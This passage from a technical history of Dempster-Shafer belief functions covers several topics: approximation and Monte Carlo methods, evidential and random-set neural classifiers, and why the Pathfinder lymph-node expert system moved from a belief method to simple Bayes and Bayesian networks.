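The factor K and the constants that turned Pl₁ and Pl₂ into distributions are the same for every hypothesis, so they cancel when we rescale. Denœux (2018) notes in *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory* that each combination then takes time proportional to the number of hypotheses.

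The three jaundice findings illustrate this. Multiplying their singleton plausibilities gives 0.30, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.08. The conflict was 0.56, so K is 1/0.44.

| Disease | Product | Product / 0.44 | Bayesian approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| hep | 0.30 | 0.682 | 0.455 |
| cirr | 0.20 | 0.455 | 0.303 |
| gall | 0.08 | 0.182 | 0.121 |
| pan | 0.08 | 0.182 | 0.121 |

The third column matches the exact plausibilities from the full combination. A program that only ranks Pathfinder's 51 diseases by plausibility can skip the division and store 51 numbers for each finding. Exact intervals still require K and the beliefs, which can be hard to compute.

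The last column is the result that Bayes' theorem gave with equal priors, so the approximation brings back the equal probabilities that belief functions were meant to avoid. It can never exceed a hypothesis's plausibility, because the singleton plausibilities always sum to at least 1. But it can fall below the belief, as it does for hepatitis, and for this reason David Harmanec's *Faithful Approximations of Belief Functions* rejects it as a general approximation.

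Voorbraak expected the replacement to make no essential difference in many practical applications. It makes no difference if someone later combines the evidence with a prior, because that calculation uses only the singleton plausibilities. It matters when there is no prior and the user wants to know how much of the evidence is committed.

Another common way to get a distribution from a mass function is the pignistic probability, which divides each mass equally among the members of its set. It always lies between belief and plausibility, and it gives hepatitis 0.600. But it doesn't commute with Dempster's rule. Converting the three findings to pignistic probabilities before combining them gives hepatitis 0.734, so a program needs the combined masses to get 0.600.

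### Dropping and merging focal sets

A less drastic approach keeps a mass function but limits its number of focal sets. Tessem's k-l-x method, from 1993, keeps the sets with the largest masses, adding them in order until the mass left out is no more than x, but it always keeps at least k sets and at most l. It then rescales the remaining masses so that they sum to 1.

Other methods move the mass of the smaller sets instead of discarding it:

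- Summarisation merges all the smaller sets into their union.
- D1 shares out the mass of each smaller set among the kept sets that contain or overlap it, and gives any remainder to the whole frame.
- Harmanec's pair method repeatedly merges the two sets whose merger loses the least belief, added up over all subsets of the frame.

*Approximations for Decision Making in the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, by Mathias Bauer, illustrates the first three methods with a mass function on five hypotheses. The function puts 0.5 on {a, b}, 0.3 on {a, c, d}, 0.1 on {c}, 0.05 on {c, d} and 0.05 on {d, e}. The table shows the results of reducing it to three focal sets. The last column gives the largest error in the pignistic probability of any set of hypotheses.

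| Method | Resulting masses | Belief in c | Plausibility of e | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact) | five focal sets | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| k-l-x | {a, b} 0.556, {a, c, d} 0.333, {c} 0.111 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.067 |
| Summarisation | {a, b} 0.5, {a, c, d} 0.3, {c, d, e} 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.058 |
| D1 | {a, b} 0.5, {a, c, d} 0.475, whole frame 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.082 |
| Pair merging | {a, b} 0.5, {a, c, d, e} 0.4, {c} 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.075 |

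k-l-x reduces the plausibility of e to 0, and no later evidence can raise it because Dempster's rule multiplies plausibilities. Summarisation and pair merging only move mass to larger sets, so their intervals are too wide but always contain the exact ones, which Harmanec considers a basic requirement. D1 makes the plausibility of e too low, because it moves half the mass of {d, e} to {a, c, d}, which doesn't contain e. Bauer nevertheless describes D1 as cautious in the same way as summarisation and pair merging.

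Bauer tested the methods on random mass functions over 32 hypotheses. Each function had eight focal sets, and the program applied Dempster's rule five times, approximating the result after each step. Bauer ran the test more than 1,000 times for each method.

| Method | Average focal sets, exact | Average focal sets, approximate |
|---|---|---|
| k-l-x, dropping at most 1% of the mass | 1,616 | 440 |
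| k-l-x, at most 30 sets | 1,448 | 29 |
| Summarisation, 30 sets | 1,589 | 30 |
| D1, 30 sets | 1,616 | 30 |
| D1, 8 sets | 1,624 | 8 |
| Bayesian approximation | 1,632 | 29 |

The 1% version of k-l-x had the smallest errors, both in the probabilities and in which hypothesis ranked first, but it saved the least work, sometimes keeping more than 1,800 sets. Summarisation was the least accurate method for its size. D1 usually chose well even with eight sets, which cuts the multiplications needed to combine the result with another mass function from about 13,000 to 64. The Bayesian approximation did worst after one or two combinations but had caught up with the 30-set version of D1 by the fourth or fifth, as one would expect, since accumulating evidence moves mass to smaller sets.

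Harmanec measured error as the total belief lost over all subsets. Finding the best merger under this measure requires trying every way of dividing the focal sets into groups, and 15 focal sets can be divided into four groups in 42 million ways. Among the faster methods, pair merging came closest to the best result, while summarisation was usually the fastest but among the least accurate. Reducing 15 focal sets to four took 0.0275 seconds by pair merging and 0.0002 seconds by summarisation. However, these experiments used frames of three to eight hypotheses, where a full table has at most 255 masses, so no approximation is needed.

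Average errors on random data can also hide serious failures, because a tiny mass can decide the result when the evidence conflicts. Suppose one body of evidence assigns 0.99 to {a} and 0.01 to {b}, while another assigns 0.99 to {c} and 0.01 to {b}. Only b is compatible with both, so Dempster's rule gives it a belief of 1. If a program first drops the 0.01 from each, only {a} and {c} remain, and the rule gives no answer because they contradict each other completely. Lotfi Zadeh used an example like this to criticise Dempster's rule itself, because a hypothesis that both sources considered very unlikely becomes certain.

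### Estimating a belief by random sampling

A program can also leave the evidence as it is and estimate a belief by repeated random trials, which is known as a Monte Carlo method. Wilson (2013, first published in 1991), in *A Monte-Carlo Algorithm for Dempster-Shafer Belief*, gives a simple procedure for estimating the belief in a set A:

1. From each body of evidence, pick one focal set at random, with a probability equal to its mass.
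2. Intersect the chosen sets. If the intersection is empty, discard it and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, count the trial as a success if the intersection lies inside A.

The share of successful trials estimates Bel(A). In the jaundice case, the program would discard 56% of its draws as contradictory. About 54.5% of the rest would give {hep}, in line with the exact belief of 0.545.

With N trials, the standard deviation of the estimate is at most 1/(2√N). Wilson asks for three standard deviations to be no more than the desired accuracy k, which requires:

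N ≥ 9 / (4k²)

An accuracy of 0.05 therefore takes 900 trials, 0.01 takes 22,500, and 0.001 takes 2.25 million. The number of trials doesn't depend on how many hypotheses or findings there are. The time for each trial grows only in proportion to the number of findings times the number of hypotheses, or more slowly for simple support functions.

Wilson timed the method on a Sun workstation with 1,000 trials and a conflict of 0.5. The next table compares it with an exact method that uses logical formulas and with methods that compute every mass. The last column gives lower limits that Wilson calculated from the speed of multiplication.

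| Findings and hypotheses | Sampling | Exact, by logical formulas | Computing all masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of each | 7 seconds | 9 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 20 of each | 11 seconds | 13 seconds | 1 minute |
| 30 of each | 15 seconds | 3 minutes | 1 day |
| 50 of each | 25 seconds | 2 hours (rough upper limit) | 3,000 years |

At a billion multiplications per second, the 3,000 years would shrink to about 13 days. The 25 seconds would shrink to about a millisecond, since 1,000 trials with 50 findings and a conflict of 0.5 need only about 100,000 random choices.

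An error of 0.05 would rarely matter in an expert system whose degrees of support are an expert's rough estimates. Sampling is less suitable for very small beliefs, because with 900 trials a program can't reliably tell a belief of 0.001 from a belief of 0.

Sampling also helps when several variables are connected. A general mass function on five yes-or-no variables can have 4.3 billion focal sets, but each trial uses only one set from each body of evidence, and each set of value combinations fits into 32 bits. The program passes these sets between groups of variables as ordinary logical constraints. Very large groups are still a problem because the sets become too large to store.

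#### How conflict slows sampling

If the conflict is κ, the program needs 1/(1 − κ) draws on average to get a usable one. This is about 2.3 draws in the jaundice case but 10,000 in Zadeh's example. Conflict can also build up from many moderate findings. Suppose each of 20 findings supports a different disease to degree 0.5. A draw is usable only if at most one finding is reliable, which has probability 21/2^20, or about one in 50,000. Each further finding of this kind almost doubles the number of draws. Barnett's method would solve this example exactly in linear time, because each finding concerns a single disease.

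Wilson concluded that the general pessimism about the complexity of Dempster-Shafer theory was misguided. Kreinovich, Bernat and colleagues (1991) are less optimistic. In *Monte-Carlo methods make Dempster-Shafer formalism feasible*, a report in NASA's archive, they find that computing a belief takes exponential time in the worst case, even if an approximate value with a guaranteed precision is enough. This presumably rests on a standard assumption such as P ≠ NP, because nobody has proved such a result without one. Allowing a small chance of a wrong answer shortens the running time, but the problem remains infeasible in general.

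The two results are compatible, because Wilson's time limit assumes that the conflict stays below some fixed level, while the worst case includes conflicts arbitrarily close to 1. When the conflict is that high, the belief depends on the few combinations of findings that don't contradict one another, and it may take a long search to find even one. Wilson didn't consider this a great problem, because such extreme conflict usually suggests that someone has applied Dempster's rule where it isn't valid. His argument is reasonable for two witnesses who flatly disagree, but less so for 20 weak findings that each point to a different disease.

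Kreinovich and colleagues also show that sampling becomes feasible under the combination rules proposed by Philippe Smets and Ronald Yager. Smets's rule leaves the conflict on the empty set, and Yager's moves it to the whole frame. Neither rule rescales, so a program can use every draw, but the answers differ from those of Dempster's rule. In Zadeh's example, Yager's rule gives b a belief of 0.0001 and leaves 0.9999 on the whole frame.

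### Limiting the sets in advance

System builders can also prevent exponential growth by allowing mass only on certain sets. If the intersection of any two allowed sets is either empty or also allowed, combining evidence never assigns mass to a set that isn't allowed. The table gives three families of sets with this property.

| Sets that may have mass | Number for n hypotheses | Number for n = 20 |
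|---|---|---|
| Single hypotheses and the whole frame | n + 1 | 21 |
| Sets of one or two hypotheses, and the whole frame | n(n + 1)/2 + 1 | 211 |
| Intervals on an ordered frame | n(n + 1)/2 | 210 |
| All non-empty sets | 2^n − 1 | 1,048,575 |

Intervals suit questions whose answers have a natural order, such as the hour of a murder. If one finding places the murder between hours 3 and 9 and another between hours 7 and 14, together they place it between hours 7 and 9. Twenty possible hours give 210 intervals, so combining two mass functions limited to intervals takes at most 210 × 210 = 44,100 multiplications. But a witness who saw the victim's house undisturbed from hour 8 to hour 10 would rule out the middle of the range, and the remaining hours would not form an interval.

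Belief functions need little more computation than probabilities if they use the smallest family of subsets, which contains only the single hypotheses and the whole frame. When two such mass functions are combined, each hypothesis can gain mass in three ways: both sources support it, or either one supports it while the other is uncommitted. For n hypotheses, the combination takes 3n + 1 multiplications. With 20 hypotheses, that is 61, compared with 20 for Bayesian updating.

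### Classifiers with one extra mass

Most recent work on limited families of subsets concerns neural networks that classify images or other data. An ordinary classifier ends with a step called softmax, which turns its scores for the classes into probabilities. Denœux shows that these probabilities are also the Bayesian approximation of a belief function, if we treat each feature in the last layer as evidence for or against each class.

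For two classes, a softmax output of 0.5 each could come from no evidence, with mass 1 on the whole frame, or from strong evidence on both sides, with masses such as 0.487 on each class and 0.026 on the frame. A user might want to know which case applies. Training the network doesn't determine the masses, because different ways of dividing the evidence among the features give the same probabilities. Recovering the masses therefore requires a further assumption.

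Evidential deep learning trains a network to produce such masses directly. *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing* (2026) describes the standard form, in which the network gives each of K classes an amount of evidence eₖ that is zero or more. The masses are:

- on class k: eₖ / (Σ e + K)
- on the whole frame: K / (Σ e + K)

With ten classes, evidence of 30 for "cat" and 10 for "dog" gives masses of 0.6 and 0.2, with 0.2 on the whole frame. The network needs no more outputs than an ordinary classifier. But with many classes, the formula requires a lot of evidence to lower the mass on the frame. With 1,000 classes, that mass falls below 0.1 only when the total evidence exceeds 9,000. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) replaces the K in the second formula with an adjustable constant.

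Sulc combines three such mass functions, which come from three output layers of one network. Training adjusts a network by following gradients, which measure how much the result changes when an input changes slightly. Under Dempster's rule, the gradients grow without limit as the conflict κ approaches 1, because the rule rescales the masses by dividing by 1 − κ. This rescaling, which also makes sampling slow, therefore makes training unstable. In one example, the largest gradient rises from 1.33 at a conflict of 0.25 to 4,999 at 0.9998, while under Yager's rule it stays at 1.

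The following results are for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The last column measures how well each method detects images from other collections. It gives the probability that the method assigns more uncertainty to a random such image than to a random CIFAR-10 image, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Accuracy | Recognising unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, with an uncertainty score computed from its inputs | 94.33% | 0.863 |
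| Evidential deep learning | 94.04% | 0.895 |
| Sulc's network, Yager's rule | 94.33% | 0.860 |
| Sulc's network, Dempster's rule | 94.26% | 0.912 |
| Five separately trained networks | 94.20% | 0.954 |

Sulc's network takes 51.9 milliseconds per pass, 14% longer than softmax. Its version of Dempster's rule did well here, but only with a safeguard that stops 1 − κ from reaching zero. Yager's rule leaves more mass on the whole frame when people disagree about an image. On the most disputed tenth of the images, that mass is 0.044, compared with 0.005 under Dempster's rule. The two rules are about equally good at ranking the images by how disputed they are.

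Five ordinary networks with no belief functions beat all the others at recognising unfamiliar images, but took about five times the computation. Evidential methods look worse on larger problems. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In one test, each method could leave unclassified the images for which its predictions were least certain, and two evidential methods consistently did worse than a single ordinary network. They were also among the worst at recognising unfamiliar images. Reducing 2^1000 possible masses to 1,001 makes the computation easy, but it doesn't ensure that the mass on the whole frame is a good measure of ignorance.

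### Classifiers with a chosen budget of sets

Random-set neural networks also allow mass on a limited number of groups of classes, such as "cat or dog". In *Random-Set Neural Networks*, Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2023) choose the groups from the training data before training. They run the images through an existing network, compress its description of each image to three numbers, and fit an ellipsoid around each class. They then assign one output to each group of classes whose ellipsoids overlap most, because the network is most likely to confuse those classes.

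| Data | Classes | Sets kept | Time to choose them | Accuracy | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 30 | 2 minutes | 93.53% | 92.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 300 | 7 minutes | 71.61% | 65.50% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 4,000 | 60 minutes | 79.92% | 78.56% |

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network and the version with 30 sets both take 1.91 milliseconds to classify an image, so the extra sets add almost no time once they have been chosen. A version with every subset of the ten classes was 92.66% accurate, less than the version with 30 sets. Manchingal and colleagues used mostly the same training settings for all methods instead of tuning each one, so some of the advantage over the ordinary network may come from settings that suited the ordinary network less well.

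*Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* applies the idea to road scenes, where the network classifies cars, pedestrians and other road users from their positions and connections. The method uses a short training run to find which classes the network confuses, then adds 64 pairs or triples to the single classes, for a total of 74 sets on a data set with ten classes and 72 on one with eight. On the larger data set, accuracy was about 75% with or without the extra sets, but the probabilities were better calibrated with them, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.132 compared with 0.178 for softmax. On the smaller data set, accuracy rose from 41.8% to 59.3%, but that comparison used only 307 training graphs, and the set-based network trained for 80 passes through the data while the ordinary one trained for 60.

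These networks output a belief for each chosen set, and the program calculates the masses from those beliefs by addition and subtraction. This can give negative masses, so the result isn't always a valid mass function. Training penalises negative masses, and Manchingal and colleagues set any that remain to zero and assign the missing mass to the whole frame.

The frame can also leave out the correct answer. *Epistemic Deep Learning* puts no mass on the empty set, because the training data contain no examples of "none of these classes". Mass on the whole frame then means that the image belongs to one of the known classes, yet the classifiers use this kind of uncertainty to detect images that belong to none of them.

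A random-set network also avoids most of the computation needed to combine evidence, because it produces one mass function for each image and never applies Dempster's rule. Combining the outputs of two such networks would require that computation. If two of the chosen triples overlapped in a pair that is not among the chosen sets, the program would have to add the pair to its list or move the pair's mass to a larger set.

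## Did cost decide what expert systems used?

Most expert systems of the 1980s did without belief functions, and a common explanation is that belief functions needed too much computation. This explanation has four premises:

1. General belief functions take exponential time.
2. Expert systems needed general belief functions.
3. The rival methods avoided this cost.
4. The builders chose the rivals for that reason.

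It is largely true that general belief functions take exponential time, although sampling often gives a good estimate quickly.

The claim that expert systems needed general belief functions is much weaker. MYCIN's rules mostly concerned single organisms, which Barnett's linear-time method could handle. By 1986 Shafer and Logan had an exact algorithm for categories arranged in a tree. Some rule bases, such as that of the oil-exploration system XX, needed more than these methods, but a computer of the time could store the 640 focal sets from XX's largest cluster.

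### Both theories looked expensive

Gordon and Shortliffe wrote in 1985 that the complexity and potential inefficiency of Dempster-Shafer theory had tended to discourage its use in reasoning systems. This is good evidence that computational demands mattered, because Shortliffe had created MYCIN and both of them wanted to use the theory. But those demands can't explain why MYCIN used certainty factors, because Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan published that model in 1975, a year before Shafer's book and six years before artificial intelligence researchers took up the theory.

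Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, who built Pathfinder, the expert system for lymph node disease, write in *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (1992) that many researchers adopted special cases of Dempster-Shafer theory to avoid the "perceived computational intractability of decision theory". Decision theory uses probabilities to choose the action with the best average outcome, weighting each outcome by its probability.

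Probability looked intractable because it could require so many numbers. If several diseases can coexist, a program with no simplifying assumptions needs a probability for every combination of findings under every combination of diseases. For 10 diseases and 20 yes-or-no findings, that is about 1.07 billion numbers.

The medical programs of the 1960s and early 1970s kept the number of probabilities small by assuming that each patient has exactly one disease and that the findings are independent once the disease is known. This model, simple Bayes, needs only 209 numbers for ten diseases and 20 findings. These programs diagnosed heart disease and acute abdominal pain, and several were more accurate than experienced doctors. Critics argued that the programs covered small fields and that the independence assumption would cause unacceptable errors in larger ones. One group of researchers did find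 that accuracy fell significantly as a program took in more findings.

The rival methods therefore avoided exponential growth in computation only by accepting restrictions. Simple Bayes needs little computation because it assumes independence, and Barnett's method needs little because it excludes most sets of hypotheses. Comparing general belief functions with simple Bayes exaggerates the difference, because only simple Bayes is restricted.

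The claim about why researchers turned to belief functions also needs some caution. Heckerman and colleagues made it while arguing for a return to probability, and they cited Barnett's 1981 paper and Gordon and Shortliffe's 1985 paper. Barnett thought Bayesian statistics worked best for someone with the necessary information, so missing information was at least part of his concern. Gordon and Shortliffe themselves said that the computation that belief functions required had discouraged their use.

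The Pathfinder team's account of its own thinking is more reliable. The team avoided simple Bayes at first, even though it takes very little computation, because they expected its independence assumption to make Pathfinder's diagnoses less accurate.

Many builders of expert systems used neither belief functions nor point probabilities. As late as 1992, Heckerman and colleagues called certainty factors the most popular way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems. Barnett's restricted version of belief functions needs only one number per rule, as certainty factors do, so the cost of general belief functions was no reason to reject it.

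### Why Pathfinder changed methods

Pathfinder is a useful test of the explanation because its builders tried several methods on the same problem and recorded why they abandoned each one. The project began in 1983 at Stanford and the University of Southern California to help general pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases from tissue under a microscope. These diagnoses are difficult. In one study of almost 9,000 cases of malignant lymphoma, specialists had to change as many as 65% of the general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases.

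The first version of Pathfinder used logical rules with no measure of uncertainty. The team soon saw that this was a mistake, which certainty factors might have corrected. But the program also went through its rules in a fixed order, so it asked many questions that did not help distinguish between the diseases still under consideration. This frustrated the project's expert pathologist, Bharat Nathwani, and the team abandoned rules.

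The team took their next design from QMR, the successor to INTERNIST-1. QMR keeps a list of possible diseases and asks questions to narrow it. They liked this approach but not QMR's scoring scheme, which had no theoretical foundation.

The team also considered fuzzy decision theory, a method for reasoning with vague terms such as "large". They rejected it because pathologists disagreed on what such terms meant. One expert called Sternberg-Reed cells, a sign of Hodgkin's disease, "rare" if four square centimetres of tissue contained one to five of them, while another used the word for one to ten. The team instead asked four experts to agree on exact definitions.

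The team tried Dempster-Shafer theory next. It seemed more principled than certainty factors or QMR's scores, and Heckerman recalls it was popular in the research group at the time. Their version, inspired by Barnett's method, assigned mass only to single diseases and to the whole frame. Nathwani was satisfied with its diagnoses.

The team then realised that the numbers they had collected from Nathwani could also serve as probabilities. They programmed simple Bayes with equal priors and switched Pathfinder to it without telling him. After running several cases, he said, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

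Neither of the team's accounts gives computing time as a reason for this switch, and it could hardly have been one. The belief method and simple Bayes both needed one multiplication per disease for each observation, which came to 51 multiplications for the 51 diseases.

### The 1988 experiment

In 1988 Heckerman tested this informal result with a proper experiment. It compared three methods:

- Simple Bayes.
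- Odds-likelihood updating, which multiplies likelihood ratios for each disease separately, much as MYCIN did with certainty factors. It assumes that findings are independent both when the disease is present and when it is absent.
- The belief method, which Heckerman called "naive Dempster-Shafer".

All three methods used the same judgements from Nathwani: how probable each finding is under each disease, and how common each disease is.

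Heckerman picked 26 cases at random from those that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani, with no two diagnoses the same. A trainee pathologist looked at the tissue and listed the findings. Nathwani saw only this list and gave a probability for each disease. He then saw the results of the three methods in random order, rated each from 0 to 10 for how well it reflected his beliefs, and gave his probabilities again. These second probabilities were the gold standard. Heckerman dropped two cases because Nathwani found the lists confusing, which left 24.

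The experiment also measured the harm of a wrong diagnosis in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. Nathwani imagined being the patient and rated how bad each mistake would be. For example, he would pay $100 to avoid taking antibiotics needlessly for several weeks, and he valued a micromort at $10, so that mistake counted as ten micromorts. For grave mistakes, such as missing Hodgkin's disease, he stated directly what chance of immediate, painless death he would accept to be healthy again.

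The gold-standard diagnosis was the one with the best average outcome under Nathwani's probabilities. Each method's diagnosis was the disease it ranked highest, and the method's loss was how much worse the average outcome of that diagnosis was than the gold standard's.

| | Simple Bayes | Odds-likelihood | Belief method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, in micromorts | 831 | 831 | 10,587 |
| Standard deviation of the loss | 4,078 | 4,078 | 19,101 |
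| Diagnoses that matched the gold standard | 17 of 24 | 17 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Nathwani's average rating, out of 10 | 8.52 | 7.33 | 0.03 |

The averages give more weight to common diseases. Using the belief method instead of simple Bayes was as bad for the patient as adding a risk of death of about 1 in 100. The losses varied greatly between cases, because the loss was zero when a method chose the gold-standard diagnosis and often large when it didn't. The belief method was still significantly worse than the others in a statistical test, with a significance level of 0.004.

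The experiment compared each method's diagnoses with Nathwani's opinion, not the patient's true disease, and Nathwani had also supplied the numbers, so it measured how well each method reproduced one expert's reasoning. The two dropped cases happened to be ones in which simple Bayes and odds-likelihood updating gave every disease a probability of zero, so dropping them kept an obvious failure of both methods out of the results. Neither point comes close to explaining a rating of 0.03 out of 10.

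### What the belief method left out

The poor result came from how the team had adapted the theory. They gave each disease a separate frame and set the mass on the disease to its probability given a single finding. The program then rescaled the combined masses to sum to 1.

Suppose three diseases, a, b and c, start out equally probable, and each of ten findings would by itself change their probabilities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows the results after all ten findings. The last column gives the results of Barnett's method for the same masses, with all three diseases in one frame.

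| Disease | Belief method, before rescaling | Belief method, rescaled | Simple Bayes | Barnett's method, one frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.999 | 0.349 | 0.994 | 0.959 |
| b | 0.972 | 0.339 | 0.006 | 0.032 |
| c | 0.893 | 0.312 | 0.0001 | 0.008 |

Each finding is evidence against c, because it lowers the probability of c from 0.333 to 0.2. The belief method cannot record evidence against a disease, so it counts the 0.2 as support. If a finding ruled out c, the mass would be 0 and the belief in c would not change.

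The method also counts the prior again with every finding. An uninformative finding leaves each disease's probability at 0.333, and the method counts that 0.333 as support for the disease. Ten such findings would raise the belief in every disease to 0.983. Heckerman suspected that ignoring evidence against diseases did more damage than counting the priors repeatedly.

In this example the belief method still ranks disease a first, but it makes the three diseases look almost equally likely. Something similar may explain why Nathwani scored the method close to zero, although it picked the gold-standard diagnosis in half the cases.

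Barnett's method gives a much better answer from the same faulty masses, because when diseases share a frame, evidence for one lowers belief in the others. It also takes linear time, so the team could have used it without noticeably more computation.

The experiment also did not test the value of assigning mass to sets of diseases, because the belief method assigned none to such sets. Pathfinder had natural categories for evidence of this kind, since Nathwani sorted its 51 diseases into 26 groups whose members had the same treatment and prognosis. One group contained all nine Hodgkin's lymphomas. A finding might point clearly to Hodgkin's disease without showing which type, and the type would not affect treatment. Shafer and Logan's algorithm could have handled evidence about such groups if they formed a tree.

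The experiment therefore compared only methods that need little computation. It gives a good reason to reject that particular belief method, but it doesn't show whether general belief functions would have been worth the extra computation.

### A more expensive model that was worth it

The team had first rejected simple Bayes because of its independence assumption, but the alternatives made similar assumptions less explicitly. Benjamin Grosof showed in 1985 that a Barnett-style belief method and odds-likelihood updating are the same calculation on different scales. If the team had derived its masses from likelihood ratios and counted each prior once, the belief method would have matched the odds-likelihood results, including the loss of 831 micromorts.

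Odds-likelihood updating assumes more independence than simple Bayes does. Heckerman and colleagues give a medical example of how this kind of method can go wrong. Peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, is evidence for appendicitis, so a rule might raise the belief in appendicitis whenever peritonitis becomes more likely. Suppose a patient has vaginal bleeding, which suggests a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. The rupture would also cause peritonitis, so peritonitis becomes more likely, but appendicitis becomes less likely because the pregnancy already explains the peritonitis. A fixed rule from peritonitis to appendicitis would wrongly raise the belief in appendicitis, whether the rule's strength is a certainty factor, a mass or a likelihood ratio.

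The team built a second probabilistic version of Pathfinder, as a Bayesian network, to represent such connections. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared it with the simple Bayes version on 53 cases.

| | Simple Bayes | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build | 48 hours | 85 hours |
| Diagnoses that matched the gold standard | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |

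By this time the system covered more than 60 diseases, and its network contained 74,854 probabilities. Nathwani had to supply 13,736 of them, and the program calculated the rest.

The network's average loss was only 16 micromorts. Nathwani now valued a micromort at $20, which made the improvement over simple Bayes worth about $6,000 per case. At $400 an hour, that improvement would cover the cost of the extra building time after three cases. The difference in losses was less certain (p = 0.08) than the difference in Nathwani's ratings (p = 0.007).

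Part of the improvement came from asking the expert better questions. Nathwani rated the network much higher than simple Bayes in 12 cases. The connections between findings helped in eight of these, but in five of the eight they helped only indirectly, by making the questions more specific. For example, Nathwani could estimate the colour of a cell more accurately when the question specified the type of cell. He gave better answers to a larger number of more specific questions, which is an argument against choosing a method only by how few numbers it needs.

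Pathfinder's builders were therefore willing to accept a more complicated model when it gave better diagnoses. This counts against the idea that they chose probability to save computation or effort. But Pathfinder is only one project, and builders with slower computers or less of an expert's time might have decided differently.

### Disputes over what the numbers mean

Dempster-Shafer theory was also "hard to master" as the literature presented it, Zadeh wrote in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986), though it had attracted considerable attention as a way to handle uncertainty in expert systems. He proposed explaining it as a search in a database whose entries can be sets.

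Suppose a hospital has records of five patients. The recorded diagnosis is "hepatitis" for two patients, "hepatitis or cirrhosis" for one, and "gallstone" for two. At least two and at most three of the patients therefore have hepatitis. Dividing by five gives a belief of 0.4 and a plausibility of 0.6 that a randomly chosen patient has hepatitis.

In Zadeh's best-known objection, one source gives 0.99 to hypothesis a and 0.01 to b, while another gives 0.99 to c and 0.01 to b. Dempster's rule then makes b certain, which looks absurd. The example is not a reason to prefer probability, because Bayes' theorem also makes b certain if we treat the same numbers as likelihoods. Each source rules out the hypothesis that the other rates highest, which leaves only b.

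Suppose each source is given a small chance of being wrong, by moving 0.01 from the hypothesis it most supports to the whole frame. Dempster's rule then gives a and c a belief of 0.49 each, and the belief in b falls from 1 to 0.015. The example shows the risk of assigning zero too readily, in either theory.

Pearl's objections are more serious for rule-based systems. Most belief-function systems represented the rule "if A then B" as a mass on "not A, or B". This is logically the same as "if not B, then not A", so the program can also use the rule backwards. In one of Pearl's examples, intelligent people are usually popular and fat people are usually unpopular. If both rules have a strength of 0.8, learning that Joe is fat gives a belief of 0.8 that he is unpopular and 0.64 that he is not intelligent. The second conclusion is unjustified, since we have no reason to connect weight with intelligence.

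Adding detail to the rules can also weaken a conclusion if the program treats the rules as independent, as in the workshop example. Suppose hepatitis leads to a complication with strength 0.7 and cirrhosis leads to it with strength 0.9. If a patient certainly has one of the two diseases, the belief in the complication is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If an expert then replaces the hepatitis rule with two rules for two types of hepatitis, each of strength 0.7, the belief drops to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.441, even though the expert has only divided hepatitis more finely.

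Pearl concluded that belief functions suit fields such as electronic circuits, where the general rules have no exceptions and only the evidence about the particular case is uncertain. This would exclude medical diagnosis, the task of the best-known expert systems.

These criticisms came too late to explain Pathfinder's switch to simple Bayes in the project's first year. They could have influenced later builders, but many researchers were not put off. Pearl himself cites nine publications from 1984 to 1989 on systems that encoded rules as belief functions.

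### Choosing an action

An expert system also has to help someone decide what to do. Suppose that a patient has either mononucleosis, which is benign, or Hodgkin's disease, and that failing to treat Hodgkin's disease is five times as bad as treating it needlessly. Treatment is better if the probability of Hodgkin's disease is above 1/6. If the probability is 0.1, the doctor should wait.

Now suppose Hodgkin's disease has a belief of 0.05 and a plausibility of 0.4. A doctor who acts on belief will wait, while one who acts on plausibility will treat. The pignistic probability, which divides the uncommitted mass equally, is 0.225 and also favours treatment. Researchers proposed several such rules but did not agree on one. A program that has to recommend something needs a rule, although a cautious doctor might reasonably want to know that the evidence leaves the decision open.

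Pearl argues that acting on belief can also lead people to pay for useless information. In his example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter will toss a coin to guess which. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter guesses correctly. Paul's belief in winning is 0, because neither result of the toss guarantees a win. If he learns which sandwich Mary made, his belief rises to 0.5, whether it is ham or turkey. Someone who acted on belief would therefore pay to find out, although the chance of winning is 0.5 with or without that information.

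Pathfinder recommended which feature the pathologist should examine next. For each feature, it calculated how much the result was likely to improve the diagnosis and subtracted the cost of examining it. This calculation needs a single probability for each disease and each possible result. With belief functions, the expected improvement could be a range, and the ranges for two features might overlap.

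The decision rule made little difference for the diagnosis itself. In the 1988 experiment, choosing the most probable disease under simple Bayes lost 831 micromorts, and weighing the consequences of each mistake lost 811. In most of the cases, almost all the probability was on diseases with the same treatment.

### Asking experts for numbers

Experts also find some judgements easier than others. Heckerman and colleagues report that doctors would rather estimate how often a disease produces a finding than how strongly the finding suggests the disease. The first number is usually a stable property of the disease, while the second depends on how common the disease and the other possible causes of the finding are.

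Suppose a finding occurs in 90% of patients with a disease and 10% of other patients. The finding raises the probability of the disease to 0.9 in a clinic where half the patients have it, but only to 0.083 in a clinic where 1 in 100 do. An expert who moved between the clinics could keep the 90% and 10% estimates but would have to revise the probability of the disease given the finding.

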